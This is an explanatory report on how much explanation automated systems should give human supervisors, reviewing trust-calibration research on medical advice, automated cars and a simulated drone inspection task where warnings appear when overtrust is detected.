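# How much explanation an AI system should give its human supervisor, by level of trust and by stakes

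## Trust, reliance and the information that can correct them

Many automated systems recommend something and leave the decision to a person. A streaming service might suggest a film and explain in one line that the viewer watched two other courtroom dramas. A hospital program might suggest a diagnosis of pneumonia and explain, also in one line, that the patient has a fever and a shadow on the left lung. One line is probably enough for the viewer, who loses only part of an evening to a bad suggestion and can switch the film off. But a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis may harm the patient by prescribing the wrong drug. Whether one line is enough for the doctor depends on information it leaves out, such as how often the program is wrong about lungs, and on how readily the doctor believes the program.

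Designers add reasons, confidence figures, warnings and track records to such systems so that people can judge when to follow them. Researchers call these people operators, users, pilots or drivers. This report uses "supervisor" for anyone who can accept, reject or override what an automated system recommends or does. The viewer and the doctor are both supervisors in this sense.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

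Most researchers take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, ships and factory controllers. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human being, will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the supervisor's act of following the system's advice or leaving the task to it.

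People's reliance on a system often doesn't match their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may trust it fairly well but keep manual control because they trust themselves more. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The errors were no worse in the familiar city, but the drivers there had more confidence in themselves. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour alone will therefore sometimes be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) measured both trust and reliance. Participants rated their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each problem, and the experimenters separately recorded whether they switched to the assistant's answer.

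Reliability is how often the system gets the task at hand right. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability. Lee and See plot the supervisor's trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and undertrust (which they call distrust) below it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* greatly overtrusted its automated navigation when it failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers undertrusted them.

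A supervisor can move quickly from trusting a system too much to trusting it too little. People commonly assume at first that a machine is perfect, according to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*. Then they see it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in a forecasting algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human.

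Lee and See add two finer properties to the overall match between trust and reliability. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A supervisor who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the supervisor trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. A doctor might rightly trust the program on lungs but doubt it on hearts, and a driver might trust a car's cameras at noon but doubt them in fog.

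The source of trust also matters. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) discusses a widely used three-layer scheme that Hoff and Bashir developed for automation in general. Dispositional trust is a lasting tendency to trust machines, which the supervisor has before using this one. Situational trust belongs to a specific moment, such as overtaking a lorry in the rain. Learned trust comes from what the supervisor has heard about the system and then from using it. Walker and colleagues fairly criticise researchers for using the last two terms interchangeably. Their example of learning is a road study in which 15 people drove a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Meanwhile, the drivers forgot the limitations described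 in the owner's manual that they had never met on the road. Their trust had stabilised even though they no longer remembered all the system's limitations, which is a reason to measure experience by the variety of situations rather than by kilometres.

### Counting the two errors

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The rate of each is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make that error. For example, a hypothetical supervisor who makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a system that is right 80 times has 20 chances to overrely and 80 to underrely.

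| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the underreliance rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The supervisor made each error twelve times, but the overreliance rate is four times as high because wrong advice was a quarter as common as correct advice.

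This supervisor accepts advice 80% of the time from a system that is right 80% of the time, which looks like perfect calibration. Yet the supervisor gets only 76 of 100 cases right (68 by accepting good advice and 8 by rejecting bad), and would get 80 right by accepting everything. The amount of reliance is fine, but the supervisor accepts bad advice in 12 cases and rejects good advice in another 12. Resolution and specificity are useful because they help a supervisor tell these cases apart, so information that only raises or lowers trust in general is of limited help.

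Suppose the designer adds a warning that makes the supervisor warier of all the advice. The supervisor now rejects four pieces of wrong advice that they would have accepted, but also eight pieces of right advice. Overreliance falls from 60% to 40%, underreliance rises from 15% to 25%, and the number of right answers drops to 72, so the warning is a mistake if only accuracy matters. It is worth adding only if accepting a piece of wrong advice does more than twice the harm of rejecting a piece of right advice. That may well be true in a cancer clinic, but it is hard to imagine for films.

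Experiments use different denominators to calculate these rates. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the cases where the person's first answer, given before seeing the advice, differed from the system's, since the advice cannot have swayed someone who already agreed with it. If the supervisor in the table had reached the system's answer alone in 56 of the cases where it was right and 4 of those where it was wrong, and stuck to it, those 60 cases would be excluded. That leaves 24 cases of right advice, of which the supervisor rejects 12, and 16 cases of wrong advice, of which the supervisor accepts 8. Both rates are now 50%, although the supervisor's behaviour is the same as when the rates were 60% and 15%. Comparisons between percentages from different experiments therefore mean little until one knows which cases each experiment left out.

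### What a designer can show

Trust-calibration information is anything a designer shows to help a supervisor judge when to rely on the system. The list below applies the main kinds to the pneumonia case.

| Kind | Example | Question it helps the supervisor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | The fever and the shadow on the lung fit pneumonia | Why might this be right? |
| Counter-explanation | The patient has no cough, and a blood clot in the lung can cause both signs | Why might this be wrong? |
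| Confidence | 70% | How likely is this particular answer to be right? |
| Past accuracy | Right in 88 of the last 100 chest cases | How often is the system right on such cases? |
| Known limits | The developers never tested it on children | Is this a case the system was built for? |
| Forced pause | The "accept" button stays inactive for ten seconds | Have I thought about this myself? |

The forced pause contains no information. It slows the supervisor down in the hope that they will deliberate. The other five fit roughly into a scheme by Lee and See, who distinguish information about a system's performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Past accuracy concerns performance, reasons concern process, and a statement of limits mostly concerns purpose.

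A designer can give past accuracy and known limits before anyone uses the system, whereas the system gives its reasons and confidence with each recommendation. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found promising results for both approaches. In one experiment they describe, people who learned beforehand what an automated vehicle could and could not do came to trust it more, whether or not it was a capable one. They also had fewer accidents with the less capable vehicle, apparently because they knew its limits.

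Much research on explainable AI has had the simpler aim of making people trust the system. Peters and Visser (2023) object to this aim in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*. They point out that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding that explanations raise trust, some finding no effect and some finding that they lower it. Lower trust may be a good result, because an explanation can expose a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They also argue that overtrust and undertrust need different remedies. Undertrust is cured when the supervisor becomes more willing to rely on the system, but becoming less willing does not by itself cure overtrust, because the supervisor must also be able to spot the reasons for not relying on the system in a given case. For dampening trust, they list examples of failures, performance history, alarms that signal a likely error, and statements of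 the system's limitations, but not supporting explanations.

Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, question whether explanations should take priority at all. They place supervisors on a spectrum from opposition, an extreme aversion to algorithms, to loafing, in which people go along with the machine out of complacency. The ideal, in the middle, is vigilance. They suggest that communicating the system's confidence and performance may do more to keep people vigilant than explaining its outputs, and they also recommend shifting tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Performance figures should preferably be continuous, so that the supervisor can see how the system is doing now as well as how it has done on average.

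A plausible reason for this is that the supervisor has to read an explanation, understand it and know enough to spot its flaws. Too much explanation can overload people so that they accept the system's mistakes. Some supervisors may not read it at all. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues describe people who follow a recommendation without engaging with either the advice or the explanation. A confidence figure is much easier to use.

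The experiments do not consistently support this argument. In a 2024 experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the researchers varied how transparent an automated aid was and whether it displayed its confidence. Greater transparency made people's use of the aid more accurate, but confidence information did not. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, describes earlier findings as mixed on how learning an AI's accuracy affects people's performance. Confidence figures can also be poorly calibrated. A display of 90% misleads if the system is right only 70% of the time when it shows that figure. And a doctor who sees 70% next to "pneumonia" has a reason to look again but doesn't know where to look, while a sentence about blood clots would tell them. Zerilli and colleagues wrote only that figures "may"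 prove more useful, and that caution still seems about right.

They also expect that curbing aversion will matter more in the long run than curbing excessive enthusiasm. Lee and See had already described how aversion reinforces itself. People do not use a system they distrust, so they never see it do well, and their trust cannot grow. But the same review also describes the opposite loop, in which supervisors check a highly trusted system less often, miss its occasional faults and so trust it even more. It is not obvious which loop does more damage, and the answer presumably differs between a film service that people ignore and a navigation system that nobody monitors.

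### Varying the information with trust and with stakes

Most designs that give information before or after use are what Wischnewski and colleagues call static, because they give every supervisor the same information. One question is whether the information should instead vary with trust. A trust-adaptive system changes what it shows according to the supervisor's current level of trust, for instance by adding reasons for its advice when trust is low and reasons against it when trust is high. Another question is whether the information should vary with the stakes, meaning how much harm an error would do, to whom, and whether anyone can undo it. Reading takes time and effort, so an explanation that a doctor needs may be a nuisance to someone choosing a film.

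Of the 96 papers in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, only two concerned medicine, and none reported a field study. The survey excluded some health papers because they tried to raise trust regardless of how good the system was.

It is a mistake to assume that more trust is always better, and the trust-adaptive approach invites the opposite mistake of treating high trust as a fault. Whether someone overtrusts a system depends on how reliable it is on the cases in front of it, which a trust rating alone doesn't show. Suppose two doctors both rate their trust in a diagnostic program at 9 out of 10, but one doctor's program is right 97% of the time and the other's 64%. Only the second doctor overtrusts. A third doctor, who gives a 5 to a program that is right 30% of the time, probably overtrusts as well. Experiments often fail to detect overtrust too. According to Wischnewski and colleagues,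 the most common test of calibration checks whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, which they can do while overtrusting both.

There is even some evidence that more trusting people can be better monitors. Lee and See report an experiment in which participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low. This evidence is weak, because the result was unexpected and came from one condition, and the scale measured a general disposition rather than trust in that particular system. Still, it is a reason for caution about treating a high trust score as a warning of poor monitoring.

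The problem is worse for the proposal, from research on automated driving, to explain only to users who distrust the system. Neither doctor would then get an explanation. That does little harm to the doctor with the 97% program, but the doctor with the 64% program could use a reason to doubt the diagnosis and hardly needs more reasons to believe it.

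## Automated driving: explaining to passengers who distrust the car

The rule that an automated car should explain itself to people who distrust it, but not to those who trust it highly, is based on an interview study with 56 participants. In *Explainable Automation*, Wintersberger, Nicklas and colleagues (2020) showed them videos of an automated car's journey as seen from inside the car. The participants rated their trust in the car in each situation and freely chose which objects on the road an augmented-reality display should mark, for instance by drawing a frame around a cyclist. The less they trusted the car in a situation, the more feedback they wanted.

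A companion article, *Evaluating feedback requirements for trust calibration in automated vehicles* (Wintersberger, Janotta and colleagues, 2021), adds a study of 21 people who rode in a fully automated car in virtual reality. They wanted feedback about the car's status and intentions, and preferred visual feedback. The article also reports a correlation between trust and the wish for feedback among 56 people who watched videos and selected objects. The task and the number of people match those in the 2020 paper, so the two papers almost certainly report the same experiment, which should count only once.

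The rule "explain to the distrusting, not to the highly trusting" does not appear in the abstract of either paper and seems to be a later reader's inference. In the abstracts, the researchers report the correlation and call for displays that adapt more to the individual. Other readers have taken something else from the work. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2020 study for its suggestions about which traffic elements a car should show.

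The correlation is weak support for the rule. Participants chose the objects they needed to see marked in order to trust and understand the car. Someone who already trusts the car has little reason to choose any, so the question itself probably produced part of the correlation. The trust ratings also concerned particular situations. If everyone trusts the car less at a busy junction and wants more objects marked there, low trust will correlate with wanting more feedback even if no participant is more distrustful than any other. The correlation would then support explaining more to everyone at busy junctions.

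### What a trusting passenger gains and loses

Later work does show a difference between people, and it supports the rule better than the original study did. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated fully automated car. Each person rode with two versions of a talking assistant. One spoke at every event, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

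Passengers found the constant assistant more disruptive than the selective one, rating it 3.71 for interruption on average, against 2.14, on a seven-point scale. The extra messages did not increase average trust (4.95 with the constant assistant, 4.96 with the selective one), although passengers did find the constant assistant more useful.

Passengers differed widely around these averages. The more a person had trusted automated vehicles before the rides, the more appropriate they found the selective assistant compared with the constant one. The correlation was 0.79, which is very high for a study of attitudes. But prior trust had no detectable relation to how interrupted people felt. The constant assistant apparently demanded about as much attention from trusting passengers as from distrusting ones but benefited the distrusting ones more, which is the condition the rule depends on.

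The other argument for the rule is that undertrust does harm. A passenger who distrusts a safe car may refuse to use it or, if it has controls, grab them needlessly. An explanation can prevent this, but it can hardly make a contented passenger more willing to ride. The contented passenger may also want to read or work, and a moving display at the edge of their vision is a nuisance because peripheral vision is especially sensitive to motion.

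### A simulator test with two displays

Hartwich, Hollander and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Improving Passenger Experience and Trust in Automated Vehicles Through User-Adaptive HMIs*, where the HMIs (human-machine interfaces) were screens in the car. In an earlier simulator study, their group had found that passengers with lower trust reported a greater need for almost every type of information. Passengers with higher and lower trust ranked the types similarly, with the car's speed, next manoeuvre and surrounding traffic near the top. The researchers therefore kept the content the same and varied how long it stayed on the screen.

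They recruited 50 people aged 20 to 38 who had never used a highly automated car. Before the experiment, each person rated from 0 to 100 how far they would trust such a car to drive safely. The researchers split the group at the median, which was 65, into 24 people with lower trust and 26 with higher trust. Everyone then took the same seven-kilometre simulated ride three times from the passenger seat, with a different screen each time:

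- A speedometer only.
- A permanent display of the detected road users, traffic lights and signs, along with a countdown to the next manoeuvre.
- A context-dependent display, which added that traffic picture only in nine complex situations, starting ten seconds before each. It was on for 26% of the ride. For the rest of the time the screen showed the speed, the speed limit, the remaining distance and the fact that the automation was working.

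During each ride, people squeezed a lever to indicate discomfort. Afterwards they rated their experience on scales from 0 to 100 and filled in a standard trust questionnaire. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if no real difference existed. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Did the screen matter? | Did it matter differently to the two trust groups? |
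|---|---|---|
| Discomfort during the ride | Yes (p = 0.001) | No (p = 0.629) |
| Perceived safety | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.042) |
| Understanding of the car's behaviour | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.010) |
| Comfort, rated afterwards | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.025) |
| Enjoyment | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.164) |
| Trust: the car is competent and reliable | Yes (p = 0.004) | No (p = 0.412) |
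| Trust: the car is understandable and predictable | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.372) |
| Trust: overall attitude to the automation | Yes (p = 0.001) | No (p = 0.462) |

The permanent and context-dependent displays both beat the speedometer on all eight measures. The trust groups responded differently on only three. For safety and comfort, the higher-trust group rated the context-dependent display best, while the lower-trust group rated the permanent one best. For understanding, the lower-trust group again rated the permanent display best, but the higher-trust group rated the two about equally.

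The two groups' display preferences are best treated as tendencies, not as proof that each group needs its own display. The tests in the right-hand column compare all three screens at once. Both displays raised the safety and comfort ratings of the lower-trust group much more than those of the higher-trust group, so a good part of the significant result may come from the contrast between a display and no display. Hartwich and colleagues do not report a separate comparison of the two displays within each trust group. They are also inconsistent about which group had the firmer preference. In the abstract, the lower-trust group only "tended" to do best with the permanent display, but in the discussion, the higher-trust group only "tended" to do best with the context-dependent one.

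When asked about the displays themselves, both groups preferred the context-dependent one, which showed the traffic picture a quarter of the time. The lower-trust group also found it more attractive, though by a smaller margin. A designer who had to choose one display for everyone could reasonably choose this one.

The higher-trust group also felt least safe and least comfortable with only a speedometer, which is the result that fits the rule worst. These passengers liked having information, but they may have preferred it less often. That is a good reason to shorten explanations for trusting passengers, but not to drop them.

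The effect may be stronger than the study found. A trust score of 60 out of 100 put a participant in the lower-trust group, although such a score hardly shows distrust. The participants were mostly young women who had volunteered, and they knew that nothing could hit them. Hartwich and colleagues expect clearer differences in real traffic and among a more varied group of people. They may be right, but that expectation alone is not enough to base a car's design on.

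### Trust against reliability

The simulated car never made a mistake, so every participant who doubted it was wrong to do so. Hartwich and colleagues studied distrust as an unnecessary lack of trust in a car that works because they wanted to know how to get people to accept such cars. Outside the simulator, some people are right to distrust the car. The table applies the rule to cars that work and to cars that make mistakes.

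| | The car is reliable on this road | The car is unreliable on this road |
|---|---|---|
| **Low trust** | Undertrust. The car explains, and the reassurance is deserved. The rule helps. | Calibrated trust. The car explains, and may talk the person out of a justified doubt. The rule fails unless the explanations reveal the faults. |
| **High trust** | Calibrated trust. The car stays silent and the person loses little. The rule helps. | Overtrust. The car stays silent, and the person who most needs a warning gets nothing. The rule fails. |

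Setting the amount of explanation by trust alone works in conditions the car handles well, but fails in conditions it handles badly. A car that copes well with dry city streets may cope badly with snow or roadworks, and a driver can pass from one to the other within a minute while trusting the car just as much. If the explanations depend only on trust, they won't change when the conditions do.

The rule of reassuring passengers who distrust the car is useful only where low trust is mostly a mistake. If trust followed reliability perfectly, the people with low trust would be those whose car was driving badly, and the rule would reassure only them. Low trust may well be mostly a mistake among first-time passengers in a thoroughly tested car. That is a less safe assumption about people who have driven the same car for a year and have seen it drift out of its lane.

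The bottom right-hand cell becomes more likely over time. Drivers can forget a car's limitations while their trust in it grows, as in the cruise-control study that Walker and colleagues describe. A car that followed the rule would show its driver less and less over the same period, so it would stop reminding the driver of its limitations just as the driver was forgetting them.

People who trust an unreliable car need different information, such as a warning or, as in later experiments on science questions, reasons why the system may be wrong. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes driving research in which the car encouraged drivers who trusted it too little and warned those who trusted it too much. Trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, and the average time drivers spent trusting the car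 too much or too little fell by about 40%. To do this, the car has to recognise overtrust, for instance from where drivers look and how much they rely on it, and roughly estimate its own reliability at that moment.

A car can also signal its reliability to all passengers, whatever their level of trust. Before the study of the 56 viewers, Wintersberger worked on a simulator that did this by smell. It released a lemon scent when the car's reliability dropped and a lavender scent when it rose. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the scents helped people calibrate their trust. The idea is sound because the signal depends on how well the car is doing, which the rule leaves out.

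### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations can contain errors of their own, even when the car drives perfectly. Omeiza and colleagues tested what this does to passengers. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on all of them. It also announced what it saw and why it acted, in one of three ways:

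- Vague announcements, which called every moving thing except a pedestrian a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". They were too general to reveal a mistake.
- Specific announcements, of which one in 22 was wrong. The car called another car a van.
- Specific announcements, of which 12 in 24 were wrong. The car called a pedestrian a cyclist, for example, or took a green light to be switched off.

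| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses to signal unease or confusion | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

On the ride with many errors, passengers' anxiety was significantly higher than on either of the other rides, and they pressed the button more than twice as often. The urge to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the one with many errors. One passenger said they wanted to look at the buildings but had to check the car's decisions instead.

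The passengers' anxiety seems reasonable, even though the errors never affected the driving. If a car labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, a sensible person will wonder what else it gets wrong, and on a real road the next mistake might matter. The passenger who gave up on the buildings was doing what a driver responsible for that car should do.

The vague announcements are more worrying because people felt about as safe with them as with specific announcements that were nearly always right, even though the vague wording would have concealed any errors. According to the abstract, vague announcements lowered the feeling of safety, but the difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is not significant. Omeiza and colleagues did not set the number of hidden errors on the vague ride, so the experiment cannot show how bad a car's perception could become before passengers noticed. Still, a manufacturer that wanted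 calm passengers and did not care about calibrated trust would have a reason to keep the announcements vague.

The rule of explaining only to distrusting passengers works poorly in both columns of the earlier table when the explanations are faulty. If the car drives well but describes the road badly, these passengers hear mistakes that confirm the doubt the explanations were meant to remove. If the car also drives badly, the mistakes are useful evidence against it, but they reach only passengers who already doubt it, and not the trusting passengers who could learn from them.

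### Wanting information and needing it

A person wants information if they would ask for it, but needs it for safety if it would improve what they do. The 56 viewers told the researchers what they wanted, and the simulator passengers rated how the rides felt. Neither group could act on what they saw, because the pedals in Hartwich and colleagues' simulator did not work and Omeiza and colleagues did not let anyone take control. No display in these studies could have prevented an accident, since none was going to happen and nobody could have intervened.

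Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes under certain conditions, but a human driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. At level 4, the car handles everything within the area and conditions it was designed for. Hamid and colleagues cite an analysis of one level 4 taxi service that had covered 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with no human driver. A passenger in such a taxi is barely a supervisor, since their main remaining decision is whether to ride again. What that passenger wants to see is therefore a reasonable guide to what the car should show. Too much trust might lead them to get into a bad taxi, but once the ride has begun, more doubt would only make it less pleasant.

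The same overtrust can be fatal at level 2. Wintersberger, Nicklas and colleagues cite a news report on a fatal crash in 2018 that US investigators blamed on Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, and a distracted driver. A driver who has stopped watching the road needs a warning, even though they may be absorbed in their phone and find it irritating.

An invented example shows how much the two roles differ. Suppose that a crash costs $50,000, and that at roadworks that confuse the car, one warning in 20,000 makes a driver brake who would otherwise have crashed. Each warning is then worth $2.50, which surely outweighs a moment's annoyance. On an empty motorway in good weather, perhaps one warning in ten million prevents a crash, so each is worth half a cent and silence is better. A passenger without controls can't prevent a crash in either place, so warnings have no safety value and only their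 effect on the passenger's comfort matters.

Trust affects this calculation by changing the chance that the warning makes a difference. A driver who distrusts the car is probably watching the road already, so the warning tells them little. A driver who trusts it completely may be looking elsewhere. Higher trust should therefore usually increase drivers' need for warnings, which is the reverse of the rule. This may not always hold, because Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high for complacency caught more of the automation's failures. None of the driving studies described here included the obvious test, in which drivers with high and low trust have to take over from an unreliable car with and without explanations.

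### The situation on the road

The need for explanation also changes during a ride. In the simulated ride by Hartwich and colleagues, discomfort peaked at every intersection and wherever the car had to deal with other road users. On simple stretches people felt almost none, whichever screen they had. The two trust groups did not differ in the discomfort they signalled with a lever during the ride, but their comfort ratings afterwards did differ. The researchers suggest that the lever may be too crude to detect small differences, or that people's existing attitudes affect how they remember a ride. Either way, a display that responded only to the traffic would have helped both groups when they were uneasy.

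Hamid and colleagues varied both the event and what the passenger was doing. Three of their six events were consequential for the passenger (a pedestrian crossing, an emergency vehicle, a blocked drop-off point) and three were minor. The table shows what the selective assistant did in each case, and how passengers rated it against the constant assistant, which always spoke immediately. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and the constant assistant's rating is listed first.

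| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Appropriate | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Speaks at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Speaks 20 seconds later | 4.17 / 5.20 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
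| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Speaks 20 seconds later | 4.05 / 5.00 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Passengers found the delayed message more appropriate and, as far as the test could tell, just as useful. They also welcomed silence about a slight slowdown, since hardly anyone wants a film interrupted for that. Stakes also affected usefulness, which averaged 4.80 for consequential events and 3.43 for minor ones across both assistants. This gap was larger than the one between the assistants.

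These figures need some caution because each combination of importance and activity had only one event, so it is impossible to separate, for example, the effect of using a phone from the effect of an approaching ambulance. Small differences are also suspect. Both assistants played the same recording at the same moment for the emergency vehicle, yet passengers rated it half a point more interrupting when it came from the selective one, a significant difference that the message itself cannot explain.

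In the most revealing case, a pedestrian crossing the road, silence nearly halved the usefulness rating. The researchers had judged that a message would add nothing, because the passengers were watching the road and could see the person. But the passengers could not see whether the car had noticed, and one objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

This objection is stronger than it looks when the driver has to take over. If the car announces every pedestrian, the driver can take silence when one steps out as a warning that the car may have missed them. If the car skips announcements that seem unnecessary, or that a trusting driver probably doesn't want, the driver can no longer tell from its silence whether it has detected the pedestrian.

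## Drone inspection: a warning shown only when overtrust is detected

A car that warned only overtrusting drivers would have to detect overtrust. Asking drivers for a trust rating every few minutes would distract them, and a rating alone doesn't show overtrust. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, devised a method that needs no rating. They tested it on people who flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, people either let the drone inspect the road automatically or inspected a photograph themselves. A warning appeared only if they kept choosing automatic inspection when it was the worse option.

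### Detecting overtrust from a choice

The method uses three probabilities:

- P_auto is the probability that the machine does the task correctly, which is its reliability.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto, which is their trust in the machine.
- P_man is the probability that the user does the task correctly alone.

Users also have their own estimate of P_man, which amounts to self-confidence and can be written P_self. Okamura and Yamada then define the two kinds of miscalibration:

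- Overtrust: P_trust > P_self and P_man > P_auto
- Undertrust: P_trust < P_self and P_man < P_auto

An overtrusting user thinks the machine is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. Nobody can observe P_trust or P_self directly, but the user's choice indicates which is larger. Someone who presses "Auto" presumably expects the machine to do better than they would, and someone who presses "Manual" expects the opposite. The designer only has to estimate which of the two is actually better in the current conditions, for instance from sensor quality and the user's results in practice runs.

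This definition differs from the usual one, which compares trust with reliability alone. Suppose a drone is right 90% of the time and its operator, working alone, would be right 80% of the time, but the operator believes the drone is right 99% of the time. The operator overtrusts the drone in the usual sense, but relying on it is still the right choice, so no warning appears. That seems sensible, because the extra trust does no harm until conditions change.

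The definition works less well for people who underrate themselves. Suppose the drone is right 50% of the time and an operator working alone would be right 80% of the time, but the operator estimates these figures at 45% and 40%. The operator will choose the drone, and the method will class them as overtrusting although they slightly undertrust it. Telling them to doubt the drone would not correct their low estimate of their own accuracy.

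People also choose automation for reasons other than trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as distinct concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI. In the drone task, the time limit gave participants another reason to use automation. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15 and the flight to the next checkpoint 10. At that pace, inspecting all 22 required checkpoints manually would have taken 550 seconds, but the limit was 510, so even a participant with no trust in the drone had a reason to press "Auto" sometimes.

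Okamura's 2020 dissertation on the same method, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, proposes replacing P_auto and P_man with expected utilities so that the rule could account for time and stakes. Suppose a manual inspection costs $2 more in working time than an automatic one, and the drone is right 50% of the time and the operator 80%. Manual inspection then prevents an average of 0.3 errors per checkpoint, so it is worth the extra $2 only if an error costs more than about $6.70. If an error costs less than that, an operator who keeps pressing "Auto" is behaving sensibly and needs no warning. Okamura did not test the expected-utility version.

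### The three-checkpoint window

The program flags a checkpoint if the user chooses "Auto" there while P_man is higher than P_auto. It shows a warning if the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two are flagged, so a single bad choice does not trigger it. The table shows this for five invented checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Better inspector | User's choice | Flag | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
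| 1 | Drone | Auto | No | No |
| 2 | User | Auto | Yes | No |
| 3 | User | Manual | No | No |
| 4 | User | Auto | Yes | Yes, because checkpoint 2 has a flag |
| 5 | User | Manual | No | No |

The manual choice at checkpoint 3 does not erase the earlier flag, so the next bad choice triggers a warning. If the user had pressed "Auto" at checkpoint 5, a second warning would have followed. The warning appears just after the click, so it can apparently change only later choices.

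### The experiment

Okamura and Yamada began with 194 people aged 20 to 69, recruited online and randomly assigned to five groups. They told participants that people get about 75% of manual inspections right, and that the drone was very reliable but weather and light could affect it. For the first six checkpoints after a training flight, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the picture darkened and the drone's reliability fell to 50%.

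Every participant's screen always showed an indicator of the drone's current reliability. One group saw only this indicator. Each other group also received one type of cue when the program detected overtrust: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a text balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea", or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes.

The results cover only 116 people. The other 78, or 40%, accidentally steered the drone far from the route and did not complete the task in time. The cues may have affected who finished, which could have biased the comparison. The article gives group sizes only for those who succeeded, but an even split would have put about 39 people in each group, of whom 29 succeeded with the text balloon and only 18 with the triangle.

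The table compares the first six checkpoints with checkpoints 10 to 15, by which time the cues could appear.

| Cue | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, bad weather | Correct reports, bad weather | d-prime, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Text | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% | 0.92 |
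| Cartoon | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% | 0.54 |

All four groups with cues shifted significantly towards manual inspection, while the group without a cue shifted only slightly and not significantly. But when Okamura and Yamada compared the groups with each other in bad weather, only the text group chose manual inspection significantly more often than the group without a cue, so the evidence for the other three cues is weak. The text balloon also became less necessary, appearing to 48% of its group at the ninth checkpoint and 7% at the fifteenth. The cartoon drone appeared to 53% of its group at the ninth and 63% at the fifteenth.

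The last column, d-prime, measures how well someone distinguishes roads with potholes from roads without them. It takes the share of potholes they report and the share of sound roads where they wrongly report one, converts each to a position on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. Guessing gives zero. Finding 84% of the potholes with false alarms on 16% of the sound roads gives about 2. The text group's score of 0.92 could come from finding 68% of the potholes with false alarms on 32% of the sound roads. The group without a cue scored 0.38, which could come from rates of about 58% and 42%.

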